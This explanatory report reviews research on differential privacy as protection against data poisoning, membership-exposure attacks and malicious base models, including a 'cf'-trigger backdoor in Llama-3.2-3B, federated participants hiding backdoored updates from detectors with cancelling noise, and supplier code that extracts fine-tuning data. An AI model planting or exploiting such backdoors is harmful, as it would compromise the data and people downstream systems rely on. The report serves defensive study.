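In federated learning, the natural unit of privacy is a participant, since a malicious one can send any update. A certificate then holds up to a given number of malicious participants, however many records each has. Xie, Long and colleagues studied such certificates in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning against Poisoning Attacks* (2023). Stronger privacy improved the guaranteed limit on the attacker's cost function, but it did not always increase the number of certified predictions.

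A prediction's certificate depends on both ε and the size of the majority, and the noise that lowers ε also makes the models agree less often. Suppose 95% of models agree on an answer at ε = 1, which gives a certificate against two malicious participants. If halving ε reduces agreement to 60%, the certificate does not cover even one. Certified accuracy is therefore highest at an intermediate noise level, which engineers have to find by testing.

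### What a certificate costs

Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each MNIST ensemble and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 ensemble. Certificates from DP-SGD also require many complete training runs, although these can run in parallel. Training takes less compute with DPA because each model is trained on only a fraction of the data. At the speeds Levine and Feizi report, 50 CIFAR-10 models take about 75 minutes on one graphics processor, and 3,000 MNIST models take about 13.5 hours. All these methods also require running every query through the whole ensemble.

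A large ensemble also weakens the protection against membership inference. Every model trained on the same scans reveals a little more about them, and the privacy losses add up. In the rough calculation above, one model had an ε of about 0.15. For answers that draw on 1,000 such models, ε rises to about 7. Quoting the single model's ε next to the ensemble's certificate would combine two guarantees that do not hold for the same system.

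Like the privacy guarantee, a certificate does not cover the data used to train a downloaded base model. Saxena and colleagues started from a model trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, so their certificates do not cover poisoning of ImageNet. The hospital group would have to rely on provenance records for its supplier's base model.

If the group trains 1,000 models but releases only one, the certificate does not cover that model. The certificate guarantees that the correct answer keeps its majority across training runs, and a single model comes from only one run. In the earlier example with ε = 0.1, an attacker who changes 23 records cannot overturn a 95% majority, but the bound allows up to a 49.9% chance that a single released model gives the attacker's answer.

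## Does differential privacy stop poisoning in experiments?

The group privacy bound has to hold for the worst possible attack, so private training might protect a model much better in practice than the bound guarantees. Researchers who tested this disagreed about whether private training helps at all and, where it does, whether the privacy guarantee is the reason.

### Attacks designed for private models

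After proving their theorem, Ma and colleagues attacked private regression models trained with two methods simpler than DP-SGD. Objective perturbation adds a random term to the function that training minimises. Output perturbation trains an ordinary model and then adds noise to its parameters.

The attacker knows about the defence and picks k training records that strongly affect the attack's objective function. In the most effective version, the attacker then adjusts those records' features step by step to lower the objective's average value over many random draws of the noise.

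One of the models predicted from six measurements whether a patient's vertebrae were abnormal. It was trained on the records of 310 orthopaedic patients, with a privacy guarantee of ε = 0.1. The attacker wanted it to classify 10 similar patients with abnormal vertebrae as normal. Altering up to 100 of the records brought the average loss on these false labels below 0.69, the level at which the model starts to rate the false label as more likely than the true one. The attack worked against both kinds of private training.

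When Ma and colleagues attacked a synthetic dataset of 317 records, altering 10 had little effect, and the attacks improved steadily as the number rose from 20 to 100. With the number kept at 100, the attack came closer to the theoretical limit when they weakened privacy by raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5.

They offer two explanations for the remaining gap. The theorem uses only the privacy guarantee and does not account for how a particular model learns, so the true limit may be tighter. Their attacks may also not be the strongest possible. They compared private models before and after poisoning, but did not test whether a non-private model would have done worse.

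### Clipping poisoned gradients

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, began by comparing the gradients of poisoned and clean records on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The poisoned records' gradients were larger and pointed in a different direction. This makes sense because a mislabelled record contradicts what the model has learned from the others, so fitting it takes a large correction. With a backdoor, the difference was clear early in retraining but faded as the model learned the trigger.

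Clipping and noise should reduce both differences, so Hong and colleagues tried DP-SGD as a defence. They aimed to stop poisoning rather than protect privacy, and many of their settings added too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee.

In the first test, a logistic regression model learned to tell dresses from coats using 10,800 clean images. The attacker added 40% as many mislabelled images, which reduced the ordinary model's accuracy by 2.8%. With a clipping norm of 4, accuracy fell by only 1.1%. Adding noise as well made the result worse.

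The second attack used a single poisoned record with a correct label. The attacker knew the model's parameters and altered the record so that retraining on it would make the model misclassify one chosen input. Against a logistic regression model of shopping records, the attack succeeded on 46.6% of targets with ordinary training and on 9.3% with tight clipping. Against an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, clipping reduced the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost 48% of its accuracy. A setting with noise reduced the success rate about as much, and the model lost 15% of its accuracy.

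Clipping was much less useful when the attacker could add several poisoned records. On the shopping data, the attack still succeeded more than 94% of the time at every clipping norm, although it needed an average of 5.4 poisoned records at the tightest norm, compared with 1.1 at the loosest. Each clipped gradient is small, but several that point the same way add up. Adding noise with a multiplier of 0.4 cut the success rate to 7.1%, but the model lost about 75% of its accuracy.

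The defence failed completely against one attack, which reduced an ordinary model's accuracy by 17.8% and that of a model trained with a clipping norm of 2 by 21.7%. Hong and colleagues call this attack unrealistic because its 4,320 poisoned records contained only three different images, one of them repeated 3,970 times. A simple search for duplicates would find these records.

The hospital group would start from an existing base model, and Hong and colleagues tested a similar case. When they trained a model normally on clean shopping records and used DP-SGD only for retraining, the single-record attack worked on 17.8% of targets instead of 46.6%. With several poisoned records, the success rate fell from 100% to 61.6%.

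### The objection from ordinary training

*Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* (Oprea and Jagielski, 2021) argues that a defence should reduce the damage to the attacker's target without damaging anything else.

They measure the first with a number they call vulnerability. Let L be the model's loss on the target input with its correct label, so that a higher loss means a more successful attack. Then

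V = (L[defended, poisoned] − L[ordinary, clean]) / (L[ordinary, poisoned] − L[ordinary, clean]).

V is the total harm to the target when the engineers use the defence and the attacker poisons the data, divided by the harm that poisoning does to an ordinary model. V is 0 for a perfect defence and 1 for no defence. If V is above 1, the target would have been better off without the defence.

The second measure, friendly fire, is the probability that the defence raises the loss on a given input by more than a chosen amount. It can be high even when nobody has poisoned the data.

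Oprea and Jagielski trained logistic regression models to tell handwritten 3s from 5s in MNIST. For each target image, they replaced five training records with mislabelled copies of the target. They made training private with objective perturbation because it becomes ordinary training as ε grows, so any difference would come from privacy. In a separate experiment, they clipped gradients as DP-SGD does but added no noise.

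| Training method | Accuracy without poisoning | Median vulnerability | Middle half of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, ε = 0.5 | 91.4% | 27.3 | 10.4 to 88.0 |
| Private, ε = 1 | 94.9% | 16.5 | 9.1 to 57.8 |
| Private, ε = 2 | 97.2% | 9.2 | 7.1 to 41.9 |
| Clipping only, C = 0.05 | 88.0% | 5.7 | 1.1 to 21.1 |
| Clipping only, C = 0.1 | 93.0% | 2.0 | 0.0 to 5.0 |
| Clipping only, C = 0.2 | 94.7% | 0.2 | −0.5 to 2.1 |
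| Clipping only, C = 0.4 | 95.3% | 0.9 | −0.6 to 3.5 |

Private training did worse than no defence at every ε, and stronger privacy made it worse. Friendly fire followed the same pattern. At ε = 1, the median probability of raising an input's loss by more than 0.1 was 28%, whereas with clipping at C = 0.2, the median probability of raising it by even 0.01 was zero.

Private models most often misclassified the inputs that were easiest to poison. On MNIST at ε = 1, the correlation between the damage from one poisoned record and the private models' accuracy on the target was −0.83. A model relies on a few training records to label an unusual image correctly. A poisoner can outweigh those records, and privacy noise can mask their influence.

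Oprea and Jagielski conclude that differential privacy is not itself a defence against poisoning. They think the successes that Hong and colleagues reported came from steps such as clipping, which private training methods often include and which make a model less sensitive to extreme records.

### How an inaccurate model can look robust

These results are compatible, partly because the studies compare different things. Suppose that an ordinary model and a private one both classify a scan, and a poisoner attacks each of them. The table gives each model's loss, with its confidence in the right answer in brackets:

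| | Clean data | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.05 (95%) | 0.15 (86%) |
| Private model | 0.60 (55%) | 0.65 (52%) |

Poisoning raises the private model's loss by 0.05 and the ordinary model's by 0.10, but this doesn't make the private model twice as robust. Its vulnerability is (0.65 − 0.05)/0.10 = 6, because it was barely better than guessing before the attack. In the extreme case, a model that ignores its training data and answers at random is perfectly private and impossible to poison.

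If the hospital group must use differential privacy anyway to protect patients, Ma and colleagues' theorem and experiments show how much a poisoner could still change. If it is considering differential privacy only as a defence against poisoning, it should compare the private model with an ordinary one, as Oprea and Jagielski did.

Their vulnerability scores can be large even when privacy reduces accuracy only modestly. Five bad records among thousands hardly affect an ordinary model, so the denominator of V is small. A median of 16.5 therefore does not mean that the attack became 16.5 times as effective. It is also consistent with the theorem, which guarantees almost nothing against five poisoned records at ε = 1.

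The effect of differential privacy on poisoning also depends on the type of model. Oprea and Jagielski scaled every image to length 1, which in logistic regression already limits each record's gradient to length 1, so differential privacy had little excess influence to remove. Neural networks have no such built-in limit, so clipping can reduce each record's influence more.

### Is clipping the real defence?

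The evidence suggests that clipping matters more than noise, but it is not conclusive. In the label-flipping test by Hong and colleagues, clipping alone did better than clipping with noise. Against several poisoned records, however, noise reduced the attack's success when clipping could not, although it also severely reduced accuracy. Oprea and Jagielski also mention a study of federated learning in which noise protected better than clipping alone.

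Their own evidence for clipping comes from a small experiment, with 20 target images and 25 training runs per measurement. Even at the best setting, C = 0.2, clipping beat ordinary training in only 60% of cases. They never tested DP-SGD with noise added, so they inferred their explanation for its success from two other methods.

Tests of other private methods also suggest that protection against poisoning does not depend mainly on the strength of the privacy guarantee. Razmi and colleagues compared DP-SGD with PATE and Label-DP as defences against backdoors. PATE trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the data and uses their noisy votes to label examples for a final model. It worked well, which the researchers attribute to dividing the data among the teachers. Deep Partition Aggregation limits a poisoner in the same way. Label-DP hides only the labels and so generally gives weaker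 privacy, but with careful tuning it could protect against backdoors better than the other methods.

### A backdoor in a 3-billion-parameter language model

Most of these experiments used small models. *Amulet* (2025), which introduces a software library for testing how defences affect attacks they were not designed for, includes a larger test. The researchers adapted Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, to classify 67,349 short texts by sentiment, using LoRA. The attacker inserted the meaningless word "cf" at a random place in some of the training texts and gave them a chosen label. The researchers then measured how often the word made the model give that label to new texts, and repeated each test five times:

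| Poisoned records | Ordinary training | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (0.01%) | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 (0.1%) | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 (1%) | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 (5%) | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

With 67 poisoned records, private training almost eliminated a backdoor that otherwise worked nearly every time. At ε = 8, the attack's success rate fell by 95 percentage points, while the model's accuracy was 94.2%, less than two points below ordinary training, so lower accuracy does not explain the result. Stronger privacy added little protection and reduced accuracy to about 90%.

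The defence had no effect against 3,367 poisoned records. The researchers explain that clipping and noise suppress a few dozen poisoned records because they are outliers, but thousands produce gradients that point the same way, so the model learns the backdoor like any other shared pattern.

*Amulet* links this decline to the theorem by Ma and colleagues, but the theorem explains only the general pattern. DP-SGD stopped 67 poisoned records, far more than the theorem covers at either value of ε, so something other than the proven guarantee must account for most of the protection. The similar results at ε = 8 and ε = 1 are consistent with clipping being responsible, but the researchers did not test clipping alone.

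The researchers also used only one size of dataset, so we can't tell whether the number of poisoned records matters more than their share of the data. A technician who marks 200 of 200,000 scans would poison the same share as the 67 records in the experiment, but about three times as many records. The hospital group would get much better evidence from testing its own model and data than from this table.

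ONION, a defence designed for this attack, did better than DP-SGD. It deletes words that look out of place, and it kept the attack's success rate at about 8% or lower at every level of poisoning while reducing accuracy by about two points. However, a nonsense word is an easy trigger for such a filter to detect. A trigger made of ordinary words might get past it, whereas DP-SGD does not need to recognise the trigger.

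The attacker in this test used a standard backdoor and did not try to get around DP-SGD. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) designed stronger poisoning attacks specifically for DP-SGD, but they did so to measure how much DP-SGD leaks, which a later section covers.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Federated learning gives an attacker more room to adapt, because participants can clip their updates and add noise on their own computers before sending them to a server. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first tested two simple attacks on a system that also screened updates for signs of a backdoor. In one, the malicious participant added noise as required, which weakened the backdoor but made the poisoned update look like everyone else's and hid it from the detectors. In the other, the participant skipped the noise, which left the backdoor stronger but made the attacker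 easier to catch.

Their adapted attack avoids this choice. At least two malicious participants coordinate false noise that disguises each of their updates but cancels out when the server adds the updates together. The backdoor then reappears at full strength in the shared model. Across four image and text datasets, the attack succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against six detection methods. Every countermeasure the researchers tried made the model less accurate or weakened privacy.

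This attack requires control of the participants' training software. A clinic that only sends scans to the hospital group's central store could not carry it out, because the group's computers do the clipping and add the noise. If the group let its clinics train locally to avoid sharing scans, two compromised clinics could be enough to attempt it.

Central training has a similar weakness if an attacker can change the code. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes malicious code, supplied with a downloaded model, that steals secrets from the data used to adapt the model rather than poisoning that data. DP-SGD at ε = 4 reduced the attack's success to zero, but it also removed more than half of the improvement from adapting the model. The researchers point out that the malicious code could detect DP-SGD and switch it off during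 training. Before relying on DP-SGD, the hospital group would therefore need to know where its model code came from and check that it is safe to run.

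## What happens when poisoning is used to expose training data?

Some attackers poison training data to expose other people's records rather than to cause wrong answers. They add records that make the model reveal more about those records, then run an ordinary membership inference attack on the finished service. A supplier can do much the same by altering a base model before anyone adapts it.

### Turning an ordinary record into an outlier

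*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who can add records to the training data once and can then only query the model. The attacker has the victim's record and its correct label, and wants to know whether the record was in the training data.

The attacker needs the model's answer to depend on the victim's own copy of the record. Adding other correct copies would not help, because the model would then be confident about the record with or without the victim's copy. How to create this dependence is easiest to see with k-nearest neighbours, a classifier that finds the k most similar training images and takes a majority vote of their labels.

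Suppose k is 5. The attacker adds four exact copies of the victim's scan, two labelled correctly and two incorrectly, plus a very slightly altered copy with the wrong label. If the victim's scan is in the training data, the five closest images are the scan and its four exact copies, and the correct label wins by three votes to two. If the scan is absent, the altered copy is the fifth closest image and the wrong label wins by the same margin. One query therefore reveals whether the scan was in the training data, as long as no other training image is as similar to it as the altered copy.

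Neural networks don't classify by vote, but an attacker can get a similar effect by adding copies of the victim's record that all have the same wrong label. The model learns that label. If the victim's correctly labelled record is also in the training data, it contradicts the copies, and fitting it changes the model noticeably. The copies have made the record an outlier, and membership inference detects outliers most easily.

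One of the test images was a photograph of a ship. Models trained with it were at least 99.99% confident in the right label, and models trained without it were at least 99.98% confident, so an attacker could not tell them apart. With 16 mislabelled copies also in the training data, confidence in the right label was between 0.4% and 28.5% for models trained with the original and between 0% and 2.4% for the others. Any confidence above 2.4% showed that the original was in the training data.

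Tramèr and colleagues trained 128 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and attacked them in several ways. These are the true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

| Attack | Poisoned records | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA on random images | 8 per target | 7% | 59% |
| LiRA on the 5% of images that were hardest to attack | 4 per target | 0.1% | 43% |
| One loss threshold for all images, no shadow models | 16 per target | 0.1% | 43% |
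| LiRA on all of another party's images | Half the training data | 9% | 16% |

Eight records were only 0.03% of each training set. On CIFAR-100, poisoning raised LiRA's success from 22% to 69%.

The second row shows that a patient with a typical scan is at little risk from membership inference without poisoning, but an attacker who targets that patient with poisoned data can remove most of this protection. The third row shows that poisoning can also replace the training of shadow models, the computationally intensive part of the attack.

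In the last row, two parties pool their data, and one maliciously gives all its images the same label. Tramèr and colleagues suggest hospitals as an example. Such partners sometimes use secure multi-party computation, cryptography that lets them train a shared model without showing each other their data. It does not prevent this attack, because the leak comes from the finished model.

Tramèr and colleagues did not try to hide the poisoned records in their targeted attack. The copies all needed the same wrong label, because using different wrong labels made the attack less successful than no poisoning. The hospital group could search for near-identical scans with conflicting diagnoses and use its provenance records to see who sent them. This search would be harder if the attacker used altered versions of the scan. When the attacker had only a similar image, the true-positive rate fell by a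 factor of less than 1.6, so the attack still worked fairly well.

A related attack targets records that are included in a model's prompt as worked examples rather than used for training. In *TabPATE* (2026), adding 20 mislabelled copies of a record raised the average AUC of membership inference from 0.73 to 0.96. The effect varied a lot between datasets. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the true-positive rate rose from 4.7% to 99.8% on German credit records, but only from 1.1% to 15.0% on blood donation records.

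### Poison with correct labels

In *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022) targeted a whole class of images, such as all the aeroplanes. Their simpler attack adds aeroplanes with wrong labels, so the model has to learn details of individual aeroplanes to tell the correctly labelled images from the poisoned ones.

The second attack keeps every label correct. Many developers take a pre-trained feature extractor, the part of a model that turns an image into a list of numbers, and train only a small classifier on top. The attacker might slightly alter a picture of a cat until the extractor gives it nearly the same numbers as a picture of an aeroplane. A person checking the data still sees a correctly labelled cat, but the classifier receives numbers close to an aeroplane's with the label "cat".

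Chen and colleagues added 1,000 poisoned images to 10,000 clean ones from CIFAR-10 and tried several defences. These are the results for one of their five extractors, with the AUC of membership inference in the middle columns:

| Training method | No poisoning | Wrong labels | Correct labels | Accuracy without poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.597 | 0.930 | 0.861 | 84.8% |
| Penalty on large parameters | 0.519 | 0.521 | 0.527 | 82.8% |
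| DP-SGD, ε of about 3 | 0.518 | 0.533 | 0.531 | 70.5% |

DP-SGD removed nearly all the extra leakage. A simple penalty on large parameters did too, and it reduced accuracy far less. But the evidence for the penalty is weaker than it looks, because the main tests used a basic membership attack with a single threshold, and defences without a guarantee have often failed against stronger attacks.

The AUC also overstates the attacker's gain. At a false-positive rate of 1%, correctly labelled poison raised the true-positive rate only from 1.1% to 1.7%, while mislabelled poison raised it to 7.4%. The attack with correctly labelled poison requires knowledge of the extractor, and it stopped working when the developers trained the extractor along with the classifier, though the attack with mislabelled poison still worked.

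*What Really is a Member?* (2025) describes how poisoned data can also make a membership test flag a record when neither that record nor anything close to it was in the training set. When this poisoning succeeds, tests that do better on clean data are more vulnerable to it. In a dispute over whether a company used someone's records, a signed list of the training data would therefore be better evidence than a membership test, if the list is accurate.

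### Why the privacy guarantee survives poisoning

The definition of differential privacy covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, including poisoned ones. Let z be the victim's record, P the attacker's poisoned records and D everyone else's. The dataset with z and the dataset without it still differ in one record, so

Pr[M(D ∪ P ∪ {z}) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D ∪ P) ∈ S] + δ.

The number of poisoned records does not appear in this inequality because the attacker has to choose them without knowing whether z is in the training data, so they are the same on both sides. At ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can identify at most 0.27% of members, whether they add eight poisoned records or 8,000. Only the limit on how far a poisoner can change the model's predictions weakens with each added record.

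Poisoning weakens the experimental case for using a large ε, because a poisoner can bring an ordinary record's exposure closer to the worst case. The differential privacy guarantee rules out the 59% attack success rate reported in *Truth Serum* only when ε is below about 6.4.

Tramèr and colleagues tried capping each record's loss, which limits an outlier's influence much as DP-SGD does, but they did not test DP-SGD itself. A moderate cap removed most of the benefit of targeted poisoning, but LiRA still worked well without poisoning. The cap had no effect on the attack by a party that supplied half the data.

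### Facts about the whole dataset

Poisoning also makes it easier to extract facts about the whole dataset, which differential privacy does not hide. *Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) gives the example of small companies that pool their emails to train a spam filter. One of them wants to know how negative the others' emails are, because that might reveal that a competitor is having a bad quarter.

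Suppose the honest companies contribute 1,000 emails, of which either 50 or 100 are negative in tone, all of them legitimate. The attacker adds 75 negative emails labelled "spam". These outnumber the honest negative emails only if there are 50 of them, so the trained filter tends to classify negative emails as spam only in that case. The attacker can then infer which case holds by sending the filter some negative emails and looking at the labels, without needing confidence scores.

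Chase and colleagues tested the attack on census records and on emails from the energy company Enron. With about 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack picked the true frequency from two options more than 90% of the time, and in some tests the options were as close as 5% and 10%. It even worked for a random yes-or-no feature unrelated to the model's task. An earlier attack without poisoning did barely better than guessing on that feature, although it had access to the model's parameters.

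Hiding individual emails does not stop this attack, because the difference between 5% and 10% of a 10,000-email dataset is 500 emails, and group privacy over 500 records gives no useful guarantee at ordinary values of ε. Provenance records can keep strangers from contributing, but the attacker in this example is a partner with a valid signature. One of the hospital group's clinics could use the same method to learn how common a disease is among the other nine clinics' patients.

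### Base models that make later training leak

All these attackers have to get records into the private training data. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), this is hard in practice because developers usually curate such data strictly. An attacker who supplies the base model does not need to tamper with this data.

Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, train an image model to have an unusually high loss on a list of records whose membership they want to test, then release it. When a developer adapts the model to private data, the loss falls sharply on any listed records in that data and stays higher on the rest, so the two groups become easy to separate. For language models, making the loss unusually low worked better. Further training reinforces memorisation of the listed records in the private data and partly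 erases it for the others.

On ImageNet, poisoning raised the attack's true-positive rate at 1% false positives from 18.8% to 50.3% and hardly changed the adapted model's accuracy. In another test, the researchers hid invented patient records in real clinical notes and adapted a medical language model to the combined data. Poisoning raised the same rate for the invented records from 2.4% to 93.3%.

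Adapting the model with LoRA, which normally leaks less, reduced the effect but did not remove it. On a set of personal details, the rate rose from 2.0% to 32.6% with LoRA and from 4.9% to 87.4% when the developer updated every parameter. *PreCurious* (2024) also reports that a crafted base model can defeat the privacy advantage of methods like LoRA, partly by exploiting the training instructions that come with the model.

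Feng and Tramèr (2024), in a separate paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*, edited the parameters directly to build "data traps", which are units in the network that respond to very few inputs. When a training record activates a trap, the resulting update writes that record into the unit's parameters and switches the unit off, which protects the stored copy from later updates. Anyone who can read the finished model's parameters can then recover the record. The researchers recovered recognisable photographs and nearly complete sentences. The altered image model was 83% accurate, compared with 95% for the original, so an attentive engineer might have noticed.

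A malicious model supplier can also extract private training text through ordinary queries. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, trained language models to repeat questions from their training data when given a secret instruction. After a developer fine-tuned such a model on 5,000 private examples, the same instruction made it output the developer's questions. The attack recovered up to 76.3% of them word for word. It depends on a common default setting that trains the model to predict the questions as well as the answers. In one test, training only on the answers cut the average overlap between the generated and real questions from 29.8% to 5.2%.

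### What private training does against a bad base model

The privacy guarantee holds for any starting parameters, even maliciously chosen ones, as long as the supplier fixed them without access to the private data and the training program does run DP-SGD. But a malicious supplier can bring the actual leakage much closer to the limit set by the guarantee.

A record's effect on a model is normally mixed with those of all the others. Feng and Tramèr designed a base model in which one chosen record sends nearly all of its clipped gradient to parameters that no other record affects, so only the noise from DP-SGD hides its contribution. For values of ε from 1 to 8, they calculated that an attacker who can only query the finished model could cause a privacy loss of 64% to 73% of the proved limit, ε. At ε = 8, some result would be about 300 times as likely with the record as without it.

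They calculated these figures from the design of the backdoor rather than estimating them from repeated attacks. In their tests, the developer trained only the last layers of a small image model, which had an accuracy of between 36% and 52% on CIFAR-10. The result still matters for the hospital group. If it chose ε = 8 because known attacks on such models fail, it was relying on the base model having no backdoor, and provenance records are its main evidence that there is none. If it cannot trust the supplier, it needs a much smaller ε.

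Zhang and colleagues used DP-SGD to adapt a model to mathematics problems and tested it against their own attack. The average overlap with the real questions fell from 50.9% to about 1% at every ε from 4 to 100. Accuracy on new problems also fell, from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%, and training needed about 1.5 times as much time and memory. The model learned so little that it is hard to tell how much of the protection would remain in a useful one.

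### What provenance can establish about a supplier

Wen and colleagues recommend that developers of base models publish hashes of the released files so users can reject a copy that someone else has altered and re-uploaded.

The check has to cover everything that came with the model, because a signature on the main parameter file would miss a backdoor in the accompanying code or in an added module. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* reports that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, require users to run the supplier's own code. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes a privacy backdoor in a small module added to a language model that several parties adapt together.

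Provenance records do not help if the named supplier is the attacker, because the files are exactly what the supplier meant to release. Public records can even help such a supplier find victims, since developers often announce which base model they used. Withholding the base model's name gives little protection, because Zhang and colleagues could also plant a second backdoor that let them use queries to identify models built from the poisoned one.

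| Attack | What provenance records stop | What private training stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records that expose a person's membership | Data from unknown contributors | Any success above the limit set by ε, however many poisoned records there are | Approved contributors and insiders, when ε is large |
| Poisoned records that expose a fact about the whole dataset | Data from unknown contributors | Almost nothing | Approved contributors and insiders |
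| A base model that a third party altered | Altered copies, if the engineers check them against the supplier's signature | Leakage about the private records above the limit set by ε | Leakage close to that limit, if nobody checks the files |
| A base model from a malicious supplier | Nothing in advance, though the records identify the supplier afterwards | Leakage about the private records above the limit set by ε | Leakage close to that limit |
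| Malicious code that comes with a model | Code that a third party altered, if the signature covers it | Nothing, if the code switches DP-SGD off | Code that was malicious when the supplier signed it |

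## How can an outsider check that private training took place?

Suppose the hospital group signs a statement that it trained its X-ray model with ε = 2. The signature identifies who made the claim but doesn't prove that the claim is true. The group has a motive to cheat, because a model trained with less noise is usually more accurate. The group could also be wrong by accident. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that one component of Apple's differential privacy framework ran with the protection switched off.

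An outsider needs evidence about the training run itself, because querying the model cannot establish that training was private. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a dishonest trainer can offer a training service that behaves privately unless its input contains a valid digital signature, in which case it trains without any privacy protection. Nobody without the signing key can produce such an input, so no feasible amount of outside testing would reveal this behaviour.

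### What the record has to fix

A privacy claim is checkable only if the record fixes everything that affects it:

| The record fixes | Otherwise, the trainer could |
|---|---|
| The dataset | Train on data other than what it declared |
| The unit of privacy | Present a guarantee for each scan as one for each patient |
| The sampling rate | Use larger batches, which raise ε |
| The clipping norm | Let unusual scans have more influence |
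| The noise multiplier | Add less noise |
| The number of steps | Train for longer |
| The source of randomness | Pick noise that happens to do little damage |
| The accountant and δ | Calculate ε with a formula that does not fit the training |
| Earlier uses of the same data | Train ten models and quote the ε of one |

The group can use a commitment to fix its choice of dataset without publishing the data. A commitment is a short value, computed from the data and a random secret, that reveals nothing about the data but prevents the group from changing them later.

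Anyone can run the accountant on the declared settings. It is much harder to check that the training used them.

### A ledger of privacy spending

Privacy losses add up across models trained on the same scans, so the group needs a running total. The simplest method is to sum the models' ε and δ values. Three models, each with ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001, then have a combined ε of 6 and a combined δ of 0.00003.

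Rényi differential privacy gives a smaller total. It measures the privacy loss of a training run at many "orders" α, all above 1, with higher orders giving more weight to rare, large losses. At each order, the losses from separate runs simply add up. If R(α) is the total, then

ε = the smallest value, over all α > 1, of R(α) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

If each run behaves like plain Gaussian noise, a run with ε = 2 at δ = 0.00001 adds about 0.08α to the ledger, where α is the order. Three runs add about 0.24α. The combined ε is lowest when α is about 8, which gives 1.92 + 1.64, or about 3.6.

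| Models trained | ε by simple addition | ε by Rényi addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 8 | 4.2 |

If the group had promised its patients a lifetime limit of ε = 4, it could train two models under simple addition or three under Rényi addition. The totals can also differ between patients, since only one model's ε counts towards the limit for someone whose scans went into only that model. The group needs provenance records to identify these patients.

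*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds up Rényi losses step by step within one training run. Covering several models would require carrying the total over from each run to the next. The paper presents the single-run total as part of what the system certifies, but its limitations section says that privacy accounting is not certified. An outsider should therefore recalculate the total from the declared settings.

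A ledger that allows only additions stops the group from rewriting old entries, but not from leaving a model out. Outsiders can at least notice if a model on sale has no entry.

### Rerunning part of the training

Proof-of-learning, proposed in 2021, relies on a training log. The trainer regularly saves a copy of the model and records which data it used in between. A verifier picks some of these intervals, repeats the training and checks that the result is close to the next saved copy. The two rarely match exactly, because different chips round numbers differently.

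In *Confidential-DPproof*, Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024) cite two attacks on this method, from 2022 and 2023, as evidence that checking training requires cryptography. The tolerance for rounding is a general weakness of partial reruns because, as Ge and colleagues point out, a dishonest trainer can hide changes within any difference that the verifier has to accept from an honest trainer.

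The method also works poorly for private training. To repeat a step of DP-SGD, the verifier needs the scans, the saved models and the noise, and anyone who knows the noise can subtract it. The group could therefore share these records with a regulator it trusts, but not with the public.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The processor then issues an attestation that identifies the program. If the enclave runs a published version of DP-SGD, an outsider can use the attestation to check that this program ran, without seeing the scans or the noise.

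Enclaves can make training much slower. Large models need graphics processors (GPUs), and Ge and colleagues report that only the newest, such as Nvidia's Blackwell B200, fully support enclaves. The older H100 must pass data through encrypted buffers, which slows training substantially, and the A100 has no enclave. When the researchers ran DP-SGD entirely in an ordinary processor's enclave, training language models took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as on a GPU, and training an image classifier took about 20 times as long.

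Their own system splits the work. An ordinary GPU computes the gradients, while the enclave keeps the official copy of the model and checks a random sample of steps:

1. The GPU clips and averages the gradients for a batch and sends the result to the enclave.
2. The enclave rejects any result longer than the clipping norm, because an average of clipped gradients cannot exceed it.
3. The enclave secretly decides whether to check this step, with a probability of 10%. If so, it repeats the calculation on the same batch.
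4. The enclave releases the random seed for the step's noise, and both sides update their copies of the model.

The order prevents two kinds of cheating. When the GPU sends its result, the trainer does not know whether the enclave will check it, and cannot shape that result to cancel the noise.

A trainer who forges 50 steps has a 0.5% chance of escaping detection, since 0.9^50 is about 0.005. To stop smaller changes from building up within the rounding tolerance, the enclave adds up the differences it accepts on checked steps and ends the run if the total passes a limit. For one family of models, this leaves at most a 5% chance that changes totalling more than 5.5 clipping norms go undetected over the whole run.

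Most of the checking happens in the background. At a 10% checking rate, training language models took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than with ordinary DP-SGD. The largest models, RoBERTa-large and GPT-2 medium, have about 355 million parameters each and were adapted using LoRA. One pass through a large text dataset with RoBERTa-large took 35 minutes, compared with 31 minutes without checking and an estimated 4.4 hours entirely inside the enclave.

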